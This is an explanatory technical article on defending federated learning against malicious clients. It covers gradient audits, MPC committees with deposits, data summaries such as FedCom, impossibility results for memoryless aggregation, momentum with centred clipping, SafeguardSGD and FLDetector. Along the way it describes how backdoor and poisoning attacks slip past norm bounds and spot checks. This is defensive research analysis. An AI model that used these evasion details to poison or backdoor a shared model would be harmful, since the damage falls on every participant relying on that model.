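Refusals and other violations leave no hash to check. Any participant can then have another one removed, but must leave too. Malicious participants gain nothing from abusing this rule. If seven of 16 participants are malicious and one of them leaves to remove an honest one, six of the remaining 14 are malicious, so their share falls from 44% to 43%.

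### The odds of being caught

If an auditor checks each round independently with probability $p$, a client that cheats in $k$ rounds escapes every check with probability $(1-p)^k$.

| Audit rate | 1 bad round | 20 bad rounds | 60 bad rounds | 100 bad rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |

At a 5% audit rate, a persistent cheater completes 19 bad rounds on average before an audit catches it. The gradients from those rounds have already changed the model, so Gorbunov and colleagues need CenteredClip to limit the damage from each one.

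In a test of the protocol, 16 participants trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Seven of them behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked in every step. The honest participants usually banned all seven within 150 steps. The odds of being checked explain this result. With one validator per step, the chance that an honest validator is assigned to a particular attacker is about $\tfrac{9}{16}\cdot\tfrac{1}{15}$, or 3.75%. An attacker therefore has a 0.3% chance of surviving 150 steps, and the chance that all seven are gone by then is about 98%.

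With strong clipping, the model needed only one validator to recover from every attack except "A Little Is Enough", which required two validators, or an eighth of all computing power. Recomputation exposes even this attack because the validator compares a participant's gradient with the one that participant should have sent, so differences among honest gradients don't affect the check.

Spot checks protect much less against an attacker that needs only one round. Without a norm bound, one update was enough to plant the lasting backdoor on barred 7s, and a 5% audit would have missed that update 19 times out of 20. In a deployment with millions of phones, the server may select each phone only a few times, so most malicious phones would finish their attack before the server checked them. Banning an attacker also does little if it can return under a new name. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest requiring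 newcomers to compute correct gradients for many consecutive steps before they can contribute to the model, so that an attacker's influence depends on its computing power.

### Audits on private data

A validator can recompute a gradient only if it has the batch. Gorbunov and colleagues assume that all participants can read the entire training set, access that federated learning is meant to avoid. A group of hospitals could let a trusted auditor inspect a few randomly chosen batches, and the Merkle tree would prove that these are the batches each hospital committed to. On phones, batches may contain private messages, and even occasional disclosure would be hard to justify.

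In OPFL, a committee recomputes audited clients' gradients without seeing their data. Its members use secure multi-party computation (MPC), which lets several parties compute jointly on secret-shared inputs. Each client first locks up a deposit, commits to its training data with a Merkle tree and receives the fixed training settings. In every round, it publishes a salted hash of its gradient and sends the committee secret shares of the gradient. The committee uses MPC to check that the shares match the hash. The protocol selects clients to audit only after this check. An audited client also sends secret shares of its batch, and the committee checks the batch against the Merkle tree, repeats the training step and compares the two gradients. The aggregation uses the same gradient shares that the committee checked, so a client cannot substitute another gradient afterwards.

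OPFL withholds an audited gradient until it passes the audit. The committee accepts unaudited gradients if they match their hashes, so the odds in the table still apply. A client that fails an audit loses its deposit. Su and colleagues calculate how large the deposit must be to deter a client that skips training in 100 of 1,000 rounds to save computing time. If the saving is worth 1 unit, a deposit of 1.11 suffices at an audit rate of 10%, and 1.76 at 1%. This reasoning suits lazy clients, but an attacker for whom a working backdoor is worth a thousand times the computing cost will risk the deposit. The privacy of the data and the correctness of the audits also depend on committee members following the protocol and on not too many of them pooling their shares.

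### Why two honest results differ

Training usually uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right. Each time it adds a 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, so the total is 1,000. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary with the hardware and software, so two honest runs can produce slightly different gradients.

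Slightly different gradients have unrelated hashes, so Gorbunov and colleagues' comparison works only if honest participants reproduce each other's gradients bit for bit. Proofs of training avoid this problem because their equations specify every rounding step, but the client then has to train in the proof's whole-number arithmetic. In OPFL, the client trains on a GPU and the committee repeats the step in MPC, which represents numbers differently, so the results cannot match exactly.

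Su and colleagues instead measure how large the honest differences are. Before training begins, they run 100 steps in both environments. For each step, they record percentiles of $|G_{\text{GPU}} - G_{\text{MPC}}|$ over all gradient entries (the 2nd, 5th, 10th and so on up to the 98th), as well as the maximum. They do the same for differences relative to the size of the entries. The limit for each statistic is its highest value over the 100 steps multiplied by a safety factor, for example 3 for a small digit classifier and 4 for the language model Qwen3. An audited gradient passes if all its statistics stay below their limits.

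Calibrating for too few steps produces false positives. With 20 calibration steps on the language model BERT, the audit rejected 32.4% of honest gradients when the inputs were twice as long as in the calibration. With 50 steps it rejected 4.1%, and with 100 steps it rejected none. Even a low false-positive rate matters if honest clients lose their deposits when rejected. At an audit rate of 5%, a client faces about 50 audits in 1,000 rounds. If the audit wrongly rejected 1% of honest gradients, the client would have a 39% chance of failing at least once. Su and colleagues saw no false positives in about 1,600 honest steps per model in the main attack experiments, but the true rate could still be 0.2%, which would give the client an almost 10% chance of failing at least once.

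A generous tolerance leaves room for manipulation. To measure how much, Su and colleagues built an attacker that knew the limits and searched for a gradient change that would pass the checks and make the model misclassify an example after one update. On the digit classifier, it succeeded in up to 90.5% of cases against RoFL's $L_2$ bound, but never against OPFL with every step audited. The smallest change they tried was 1% of the gradient's length. A client could add a smaller bias in the same direction for hundreds of rounds, and tests of single updates would not reveal the accumulated effect.

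### Summaries of the data

Proofs and audits don't evaluate the committed dataset itself. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2021) try to do so in *FedCom*. They borrow the term "commitment" from cryptography but use it for a small artificial dataset that each client sends to the server in readable form. To build it, the client takes each of its real examples and averages the ones most similar to it. The artificial dataset should follow the same distribution as the real data without containing any real example.

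The server then compares the summaries using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the points of one dataset must move to turn it into the other. The distance from the values 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 3 and 4 is 1, because each value moves by 1. The distance from 1, 2 and 3 to 11, 12 and 13 is 10. The server gives a low score to clients whose summaries are far from all the others. Zhao and colleagues assume that honest datasets differ only to a limited extent, just as two faces differ less from each other than a face does from an aeroplane.

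The server also tests each client's model on that client's own summary. Let $l_i$ be the amount by which local training reduced the loss there. If it is zero or negative, the server ignores the client. Otherwise the client receives the score

$$TC_i = \frac{1}{\sum_{l_j > 0} |l_i - l_j|}$$

which favours clients that progress at a similar pace. If four clients reduce their losses by 0.28, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.90, the first three score about 1.5 and the last 0.56. This test suits non-IID data better than comparing the updates, because the server measures each model on data like the client's own. On its own it would miss data poisoning. A client that summarises its poisoned data and trains on them makes good progress on the summary, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, so they need the Wasserstein distance too.

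The distance responds to large changes in a dataset but barely to small ones. If a client falsifies 1% of its examples and each moves by 10, the dataset as a whole moves by only 0.1. Honest clients' datasets can easily differ by more than that because their handwriting or patients differ. A backdoor on a few barred 7s would therefore go unnoticed, while a hospital that treats a rare disease could look like an outlier. The client also doesn't have to compute the summary from the data it trains on. It could summarise clean data and train on those plus a few backdoor examples, and its model would still show improvement when tested on the summary. The method also requires the server to see every client's model, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation.

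### Honest training on false data

A client that commits to falsified data and trains on them correctly passes both a proof of training and a recomputation audit, just as it passes PoCoFL's loss rule. In *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers training of decision-tree models, soundness means that whoever produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which the training algorithm yields the model, but the dataset need not describe anything real. Su and colleagues likewise say that OPFL cannot prevent data poisoning. Their audit caught every client that flipped labels, but only because the committee repeated the step with the original labels. If the clients had committed to the flipped labels from the start, their gradients would have matched the committee's.

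If the client can choose any numbers as its data, a proof of training barely restricts the client's update. In the one-parameter example, replacing the correct answer of 0.5 with −50 changes the update from −0.1 to −17.8, and all four equations still hold. The proof should therefore also show that every pixel lies in the permitted range and every label is one of the allowed classes, although an attacker can still label an image of a 7 as a 1 within these limits.

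Verifying that clients really trained forces an attacker to switch from model poisoning to data poisoning. This would greatly weaken the attack in the word-prediction task of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, but would weaken it much less on the rare images that Lycklama and colleagues tested.

Once a client has committed to its data, the server can ask questions about them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, in which a company that trains a model first proves that its committed model came from its committed data. Auditors can later request the result of any function of the two. A server could use the same approach to ask a client how many examples it has in each class or how many are duplicates. But to count mislabelled 7s, the function would have to identify 7s more reliably than the existing labels.

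### Would signed data help?

A device or institution could sign each record as soon as it creates it, as when a medical scanner signs an image or a bank signs a transaction. The client would then prove in zero knowledge that every example in its committed dataset has a valid signature from an approved source, without revealing the examples or signatures. A bank could also publish a commitment to the set of all records it has approved, and the client would prove that each of its examples is in that set.

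Signatures would rule out invented inputs, such as images of random noise, as long as the attacker cannot extract the signing key from the device. They protect labels less well, because the scanner can sign an image, but the diagnosis comes from a doctor at the hospital that trains the model. If the hospital is the attacker, it can attach a false diagnosis to a genuine image. A signature from a phone keyboard proves that someone typed the text on that phone, but the attacker can type anything. It can also point a camera with a valid key at a picture it has prepared.

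A client could also train only on those genuine records that push the model toward the result it wants. To prevent this, the source would have to commit to the full list of the client's records, and the client would have to prove that it used them all. Cropping and resizing an image also invalidate its signature, so the proof would have to cover these steps too. Signed data would help most when an independent party supplies both the input and the label, as when a laboratory signs a blood sample's measurements together with the result of a confirmatory test. A hospital training on this data could still leave out samples, but it could not change their measurements or test results.

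## Why look at more than one round?

Most of the checks described so far evaluate each update on its own. An attacker can therefore choose a manipulation too small to notice in any one round and repeat it every round.

In a single coordinate of the updates, an honest client's value varies around the correct one because the client trains on small random batches, say with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker's values vary just as much but also include a constant bias of 0.2. After $T$ rounds, the biases add up to $0.2\,T$, while the random errors partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{T}$. The last column below shows how often an observer who sees one client's total could correctly tell whether that client is the attacker, assuming both answers are equally likely and the errors are normally distributed.

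| Rounds | Accumulated bias | Accumulated noise | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 54% |
| 25 | 5 | 5 | 69% |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 84% |
| 400 | 80 | 20 | 98% |

A constant bias of $b$ per round adds up to as much as the accumulated noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$ per round, after $(\sigma/b)^2$ rounds. With $\sigma = 1$, an attacker that halves its bias from 0.2 to 0.1 stays below the noise for 100 rounds instead of 25, and by then its total push is 10 instead of 5.

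The attacker's bias also accumulates in the global model, because the attacker pushes the model in the same direction every round while honest errors push it back and forth. The model stops drifting only when it is far enough from its optimum for the honest gradients to cancel the attacker's push. If the loss curves gently, the model can end up a long way from the optimum.

### Why rules without memory fail

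The attack "A Little Is Enough" works like this. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved that no aggregation rule can stop it using only the current round. They assume that all honest clients minimise the same smooth loss and that their gradients are correct on average, with independent errors of variance at most $\sigma^2$. A fixed fraction $\delta$ of the clients is Byzantine, and these clients know everything the others compute.

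The result covers every algorithm whose output stays the same if someone shuffles the clients' names in each round, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. The proof describes two situations that such an algorithm cannot distinguish. The following version uses $\sigma = 1$ and a model with one parameter $x$, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves.

- **Everyone is honest.** The loss is $\frac{\mu}{2}x^2 - 0.2x$, with its minimum at $0.2/\mu$. A client's gradient is usually $\mu x$, but with probability 1/25 it is $\mu x - 5$. The average is $\mu x - 0.2$, as it should be, and the variance is just under 1.
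- **Some clients are Byzantine.** The loss is $\frac{\mu}{2}x^2$, with its minimum at 0, and honest clients always send $\mu x$. In each round, some of the Byzantine clients send $\mu x - 5$, as many as chance would have produced if everyone were honest.

With 120 clients, the server receives about five copies of $\mu x - 5$ per round in both situations. An algorithm that ignores names must produce the same model in both, so it is wrong in at least one. The two minima are 0.2 apart for $\mu = 1$ and 20 apart for $\mu = 0.01$. In general, the expected loss after $t$ rounds exceeds the minimum by at least

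$$\Omega\left(\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}\right)$$

where $\Omega$ stands for a constant multiple. The proof requires $\delta n \ge 4(1 + \log t)$, so that chance rarely calls for more outliers than there are Byzantine clients. In the example, 28 or 29 Byzantine clients are enough for 400 rounds. Training longer does not reduce the error.

A server that records which client sent each outlier could easily tell whether all 120 clients are honest or 28 of them are Byzantine. If all are honest, each client will have sent an outlier about 16 times after 400 rounds. If 28 are Byzantine, those 28 will have sent one about 69 times each, and the other 92 never.

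Using information from earlier rounds only works if clients keep the same identities. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if a different set of clients could be Byzantine in every round, their impossibility result would apply to every algorithm, with or without memory. They suggest registering all participants in advance. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, a 2024 paper on attackers that change over time, limits the damage from outdated history by averaging over only on the order of $\log T$ rounds.

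Selecting only a few clients per round causes a further problem, described in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025). Sooner or later, Byzantine clients will form a majority of those selected. If they make up 20% of a large population and the server picks ten clients at random, this happens in about six of every 1,000 rounds. In those rounds, no rule that uses only the current vectors can reliably identify the honest ones.

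### Momentum and centred clipping

The remedy of Karimireddy and colleagues leaves the record-keeping to the clients. Instead of its latest gradient $g_i$, each client sends its momentum, a running average of its gradients:

$$m_i^{t} = (1-\beta)\,g_i^{t} + \beta\, m_i^{t-1}$$

Momentum with coefficient $\beta$ averages over roughly the last $1/(1-\beta)$ rounds. If the errors in each round are independent with standard deviation 1, the momentum's error settles at $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$, which is 0.23 for $\beta = 0.9$ and 0.07 for $\beta = 0.99$. Averaging does not shrink a constant bias of 0.2, so with $\beta = 0.99$ the bias is almost three times as large as the noise. Byzantine clients can still send anything in place of momentum, but the honest vectors now lie so close together that a Byzantine vector can deviate from them much less without standing out.

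Momentum also contains gradients from older versions of the model, which are misleading if the model has changed a lot since then. The proof therefore makes $1-\beta$ proportional to the learning rate, so a longer memory requires smaller steps.

The server still needs a rule for combining the momentum vectors, and the median can itself introduce bias. For example, if the errors have density $3/x^4$ for $x \ge 1$, their mean is 1.5 but their median is about 1.26, so a median over many clients is off by about 0.24 in every round, even without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues saw this effect on a set of handwritten digits in which each class was half as common as the one before. Rules based on the median reached only 75% accuracy, which is the combined share of the two most common classes.

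They propose centred clipping instead. The server starts from a guess $v$, normally the previous round's result, and limits how far each client can pull it away:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - v)\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\|m_i - v\|}\right)$$

In the opening section's example, nine similar values average 1.0 and the attacker sends −29. With $v = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the honest values differ from $v$ by 0.9 in total, and clipping reduces the attacker's difference from −29.9 to −0.5. The result is $0.9 + 0.4/10 = 0.94$. This is a norm bound measured from the expected update instead of from zero, so it can be much tighter than an ordinary one. Since $v$ is public, clients could clip their own vectors before masking them for secure aggregation. A proof like RiseFL's that an update lies within a given distance of a public vector could then enforce the clipping.

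With momentum and a suitable aggregation rule, the squared gradient of the loss, averaged over $T$ rounds, is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n} + \delta\right)}$$

This error tends to zero as training continues, unlike the error of a memoryless rule. The proof for centred clipping allows at most 10% of clients to be Byzantine and contains a constant of 4,000, so it establishes how the error shrinks but not how large it will be in practice. The server must also choose $\tau$ to match the spread of the honest vectors without knowing that spread.

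### Adding up each client's gradients

Momentum limits a persistent attacker's influence without identifying it. SafeguardSGD, by Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, removes clients that drift away from the others. In each round, the server takes these steps:

1. It adds each client's new gradient to that client's running total $B_i$, which starts at zero in each window of rounds. (The published version rescales all the totals by a common factor.)
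2. It looks for a client whose total lies within a distance $\mathfrak{T}$ of more than half of all totals, and uses this total, $B_{\text{med}}$, as a stand-in for the median.
3. It excludes every client with $\|B_i - B_{\text{med}}\| > 2\mathfrak{T}$ from the next round onwards.
4. It updates the model with the average gradient of the clients that had not been excluded before this round.

An honest client's total drifts from the others in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, while the total of a client with a constant bias drifts in proportion to $t$. Suppose the window in the example with a bias of 0.2 lasts 400 rounds, and the server excludes totals more than 60 away from the reference, which is three standard deviations of an honest total at the end of the window. If the reference stays near the correct total, the attacker crosses this limit after about 300 rounds. About one in 200 honest clients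 also crosses it at some point in the window.

The full method uses a short and a long window at the same time. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings and high probability, it never excludes an honest client, even if almost half of the clients are Byzantine. A Byzantine client may escape exclusion, but then its accumulated bias can grow only like $\sqrt{T}$, as honest noise does. For a model with $d$ parameters and a Byzantine fraction $\delta$, the number of rounds needed is, up to logarithmic factors,

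$$T \approx \left(\delta^2 + \frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{d\,\big(f(x_0) - \min f\big)}{\varepsilon^4}$$

where $f(x_0)$ is the initial loss. For a constant fraction of these rounds, the gradient is then no longer than $\varepsilon$ and the loss has no direction that curves steeply downwards, so the model is near a local minimum. If a small gradient is enough, one window suffices and the factor $d$ disappears.

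The thresholds in the proof are very conservative. The simpler version with one window assumes that every gradient lies within distance 1 of the true one and uses $\mathfrak{T} = 8\sqrt{T\log(16nT/p)}$, where $p$ controls the probability of failure. For ten clients, 400 rounds and $p = 1\%$, this gives about 630. A client would have to drift by almost 1,270 to be excluded, which is impossible because two totals can differ by at most 800 after 400 rounds. Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead set the thresholds in their experiments by running the task on an honest client in advance. With four attackers among ten clients, SafeguardSGD then kept its accuracy on CIFAR-10 near 92% under an attack that reduced the median's accuracy to 21%.

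Karimireddy and colleagues criticise the method because exclusion takes effect one round late. A client can behave well, then send one enormous vector and ruin the model before the server removes that client. Allen-Zhu and colleagues assume that an additional check catches such vectors, and a norm bound, which clients can prove in zero knowledge that they satisfy, would do so. Permanent exclusion is also risky because the server may exclude an honest client by mistake. The server can readmit all excluded clients at the end of each long window, which helps those that failed temporarily but also lets attackers return.

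### When honest clients have a bias of their own

Momentum with centred clipping and SafeguardSGD both rely on the assumption that all honest clients' gradients have the same average. Under this assumption, averaging over time brings honest clients' gradients closer together while the attacker's stays apart. With non-IID data, an honest client's average gradient differs from the overall average by an amount that depends on its data. If a hospital's patients shift its gradient by 0.2 each round, it will have drifted by 80 after 400 rounds, as much as an attacker who adds the same shift.

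History can then reinforce a wrong decision. In the opening section's example of scattered updates, the honest clients sent −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the attacker sent −2.9. Noise would average out over time, but if the spread comes from the clients' data and they send similar values for 100 rounds, the median total is 50, the attacker's total is −290 and the total of the honest client with the most unusual data is 500. That honest client is 450 from the median and the attacker is 340 from it, so SafeguardSGD would exclude the honest client first.

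Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in a follow-up, *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, that no algorithm can avoid this problem in general. If the honest gradients have a mean squared distance of up to $G^2$ from their average, then in some cases the squared gradient norm of the final model's loss is at least of order $\delta G^2$. The bound holds however many rounds the server observes.

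In a small example, ten hospitals train a single parameter $\theta$. Hospital $i$ has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - a_i)^2$, so $\theta = a_i$ fits its data best. Hospitals 1 and 2 report gradients that correspond to $a_i = 10$, and the other eight report gradients that correspond to $a_i = 0$. The server knows that two hospitals are malicious, but not which two. If they are hospitals 9 and 10, the best model for the honest ones is $\theta = 20/8 = 2.5$. If they are hospitals 1 and 2, it is $\theta = 0$. Every hospital sends the same gradients under its own name in both cases, so even a perfect record of all rounds would not help the server tell them apart. The safest choice is $\theta = 1.25$, which puts the honest hospitals' average loss 0.78 above its minimum in either case.

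### How much differing data costs

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, used a similar pair of scenarios to calculate the unavoidable error. They describe the differences between honest clients with two numbers, $G$ and $B$:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\|\nabla f_i - \nabla f\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla f\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of honest clients, $f_i$ is the loss of client $i$, and $f$ is the average honest loss. $G$ measures disagreement that remains at the best common model, and $B$ measures disagreement that grows as the model moves away from it. For example, if one client's gradient is $\theta$ and another's is always 0, their average is $\theta/2$ and each differs from it by $\theta/2$, so $G = 0$ and $B = 1$.

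With $f_B$ Byzantine clients among $n$, an algorithm can guarantee a limited error for all such losses only if

$$\frac{f_B}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2}$$

and even then the excess loss can be as high as

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f_B}{n - (2+B^2)f_B}\cdot G^2$$

The familiar limit of one half therefore applies only if $B = 0$. It drops to one third for $B = 1$ and to one tenth for $B^2 = 8$. In the hospital example, $\mu = 1$, $B = 0$ and $G^2 = 18.75$, and the formula gives the same 0.78. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) restates the limit and attributes it to being unable to distinguish Byzantine clients from honest ones with outlying losses.

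Researchers have tried to make updates more alike before aggregating them. Bucketing, from the follow-up by Karimireddy and colleagues, averages random groups of $s$ updates and applies the robust rule to the averages. This reduces the variance by a factor of $s$, but one Byzantine client can corrupt a whole group's average, so the Byzantine share may rise by the same factor. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that an unlucky grouping may not reduce the differences between updates, so it averages each update with its nearest neighbours instead. Such methods can bring a rule closer to the theoretical limit but not past it.

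Momentum does not lower the limit either. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, separated the effects of noisy gradients and differing data. Let $\kappa$ be the factor by which a rule's squared error can exceed the variance of the honest vectors it receives. Without momentum, the error that remains after long training is of the order

$$\frac{\kappa\,(\sigma^2 + G^2)}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

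Momentum removes the error from $\sigma^2$, which comes from noise, but not the error from $G^2$. Ruan and colleagues also constructed cases in which these methods cannot avoid the error from $G^2$. Their experiments on handwritten digits with 17 clients and no attackers fit the theory. When the clients had similar data and trained on one example at a time, momentum brought robust rules close to the accuracy of plain averaging. With very different data and batches of 64, momentum made almost no difference, and the robust rules remained less accurate than plain averaging.

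More computation has a similarly limited effect. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, divide the error into an optimisation part, which shrinks as clients compute more gradients, and a Byzantine part, which does not. Even their faster methods, which take close to the fewest possible steps, reduce only the optimisation part.

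Larger batches can reduce the effect of $B$. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for linear regression, the term corresponding to $B^2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is now the number of new examples each client uses per round. With enough examples, the guarantee no longer requires $\kappa B^2 < 1$. But an error of $\kappa$ times the differences between the clients' true models remains however large the batches are. The analysis also assumes that inputs vary in the same way at every client and that every round uses fresh data, which is not the case for a hospital that trains repeatedly on the same records.

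If one model can fit every honest client's data perfectly, as a very large network sometimes can, all honest gradients are zero at the optimum, so $G = 0$. Karimireddy and colleagues proved in their follow-up that training can then reach the optimum if $B$ and the Byzantine share are small enough. Honest clients' gradients become more similar during training, which makes a persistent attacker easier to recognise. However, the theorem concerns the average loss of honest clients, and a backdoor on inputs that none of them have does not raise that loss.

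The impossibility results also assume that an attacker can behave from the first round like an honest client with unusual data. If an attacker instead trains honestly for 200 rounds before biasing its updates, its behaviour changes, and a server can look for that change without assuming that clients have similar data.

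## How can a client's past updates expose a manipulated one?

A server that keeps each client's last update can roughly predict what an honest client would send next and compare that prediction with the update it receives. *FLDetector* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) bases its detector on this idea. It looks at how each client's gradient changes from one round to the next, whereas SafeguardSGD compares clients' accumulated gradients with one another.

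### Predicting the next gradient

Suppose client $i$ sends the gradient $g_i^t$ of its loss on all its data, calculated at the current global model $w^t$. When the model changes, the gradient changes by an amount that depends on how sharply the loss curves:

$$g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + H_i^t\,(w^t - w^{t-1})$$

Here $H_i^t$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, averaged along the straight line between the two models. The equation holds exactly for every honest client, including one with unusual data.

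The server doesn't know the clients' Hessians, and for a model with a million parameters each would have a trillion entries. FLDetector therefore estimates a single Hessian for all clients with L-BFGS, a standard method from numerical optimisation. The server stores the last ten changes in the global model, $\Delta w$, and the corresponding changes in the combined gradient, $\Delta g$. It starts with a matrix $B$ that has the same curvature in every direction and corrects it for one stored pair at a time:

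$$B_{\text{new}} = B - \frac{B\,\Delta w\,\Delta w^{\top} B}{\Delta w^{\top} B\,\Delta w} + \frac{\Delta g\,\Delta g^{\top}}{\Delta g^{\top}\Delta w}$$

After each correction, $B_{\text{new}}\,\Delta w = \Delta g$, so the matrix reproduces the change that the server observed. For example, take two parameters and a starting curvature of 2 in both directions. If the model moved by $(1, 0)$ and the gradient changed by $(3, 0)$, the correction raises the curvature in the first direction to 3 and leaves the second at 2. In practice the server calculates only the product of the estimate $\hat H^t$ with the latest model change, which is all it needs for the prediction

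$$\hat g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + \hat H^t\,(w^t - w^{t-1})$$

With one parameter, the estimated Hessian is $\Delta g/\Delta w$. In this example, each client has the loss $(w - a_i)^2$, whose gradient is $2(w - a_i)$ and whose curvature is 2. The server uses a learning rate of 0.1 and combines the gradients with the median, which here always comes from an honest client with $a_i = 0$. The first two combined gradients are 10 and 8, so $w$ moves from 5 to 4 and then to 3.2. The server estimates a curvature of $(8-10)/(4-5) = 2$ and predicts that every client's gradient will change by $2 \cdot (3.2 - 4) = -1.6$ in the next round.

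Two other clients both have $a_i = 1$, but one of them reverses its gradient in every round.

| Client | Sent at $w = 4$ | Predicted at $w = 3.2$ | Sent at $w = 3.2$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Reversing | −6 | −7.6 | −4.4 | 3.2 |

The honest client's prediction error would be zero for any $a_i$. With $a_i = 10$, for instance, it would send −12 and then −13.6. These updates would look like an attack when compared with the other clients' gradients, but they match the server's predictions exactly.

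Honest clients lose this advantage if their losses have different curvatures. For example, the loss $3(w-1)^2$ has a curvature of 6, so the client's gradient changes by −4.8 instead of −1.6. Its error is 3.2, the same as the attacker's.

### From errors to a verdict

In each round, the server turns the prediction errors into a decision as follows:

1. It measures the distance between each client's predicted and actual gradient.
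2. It divides each distance by the sum of all clients' distances, so that rounds with large and small model changes count equally.
3. It averages the results over the last ten rounds to get each client's suspicion score.
4. It uses the gap statistic to test whether the scores form more than one cluster.
5. If they do, it splits the clients into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each score to the nearer cluster mean, and treats the cluster with the higher scores as malicious.
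6. It removes these clients and restarts training with the others.

The gap statistic first rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then checks whether splitting them into clusters tightens them more than it would random points spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose that nine honest clients have errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 in every round because of random noise, and the attacker has 3.2. Putting the attacker in its own cluster reduces the sum of squared distances to the cluster means from 0.80 to 0.013, a factor of 60. The factor is only about four or five for evenly spread points, so the server concludes that there is more than one cluster and flags the attacker.

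Because of the rescaling, only the relative sizes of the errors affect the scores. If all ten errors were a hundred times smaller, the scores would be identical and the server would flag the same client. The server can therefore remove an honest client from a group with no attacker because that client's errors, though tiny, are several times larger than everyone else's.

### What the theorem covers

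Zhang and colleagues prove that an honest client's expected suspicion score is lower than a malicious client's in every round if

- all clients' data are independent and identically distributed,
- the server combines the gradients by plain averaging,
- each malicious client reverses its true gradient in every round, and
- the learning rate is below $1/((N+2)L)$.

Here $N$ is the number of rounds in the scoring window and $L$ is an upper bound on how fast any client's gradient can change as the model changes. With $N = 10$, the learning rate must be below $1/(12L)$. In the example, $L = 2$, so the limit is about 0.042, although the method also worked at 0.1.

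Few real deployments meet these conditions. Identically distributed data give all clients the same expected curvature, which removes the main source of error for honest clients. A server that expects attackers is unlikely to use plain averaging, and most attackers do more than reverse their gradients. The derivation also assumes that clients send gradients computed on all their data, but clients usually take several steps on random batches, which adds noise that the server cannot predict. A lower expected score also doesn't guarantee that the clustering will separate the two groups in a particular run.

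The published proof also has a gap because it adds the malicious client's gradients from two successive rounds, when it should take their difference for a client that reverses both. The sum is correct only in the round when a client switches from honest to reversed gradients. In the example, a client that switches would send 6 and then −4.4. The server would predict 4.4, giving an error of 8.8, compared with 3.2 for the client that always reverses. A smaller learning rate makes the model move less, which reduces the error of the client that always reverses but raises the proof's lower bound on the difference between the two clients.

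The theorem places no limit on the number of attackers either, but a limit is needed with plain averaging. If a share $\delta$ of clients with identical data reverse their gradients, the average is $(1-2\delta)$ times the true gradient, and the estimated curvature shrinks by the same factor. With one parameter, the errors relative to the true change in the gradient are $2\delta$ for honest clients and $2 - 2\delta$ for attackers. With 28% attackers, they are 0.56 and 1.44, which still separates the groups. With 80% attackers, they are 1.6 and 0.4, so the honest clients look four times as suspicious as the attackers.

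### The 2022 experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested FLDetector on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, each divided unevenly among 100 clients, and on FEMNIST handwritten characters, with 300 writers as clients. In each test, 28% of the clients were malicious, and all clients took part in every round. The server began looking for attackers in round 50 because training can be unstable in the first few dozen rounds.

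The untargeted attack optimised its updates against the server's aggregation rule. With the median as that rule, the global model reached the following accuracies.

| Dataset | Attack, no detector | Attack, with FLDetector | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 69.5% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.8% | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| FEMNIST | 14.3% | 63.2% | 64.4% |

The tests also included three backdoor attacks. In one, clients multiplied their updates by 100. In another, each group of clients trained on a different part of the trigger pattern. The third was a backdoor version of "A Little Is Enough". On CIFAR-10, these backdoors succeeded more than 90% of the time against the median alone and less than 3% of the time with the detector.

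MNIST was a much easier test, since the median alone had kept two of the three backdoors to a success rate of 0.5%. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that about 30% used only MNIST, which it calls intrinsically robust, and 40% used simplistic attacks. FLDetector's original evaluation was broader than those.

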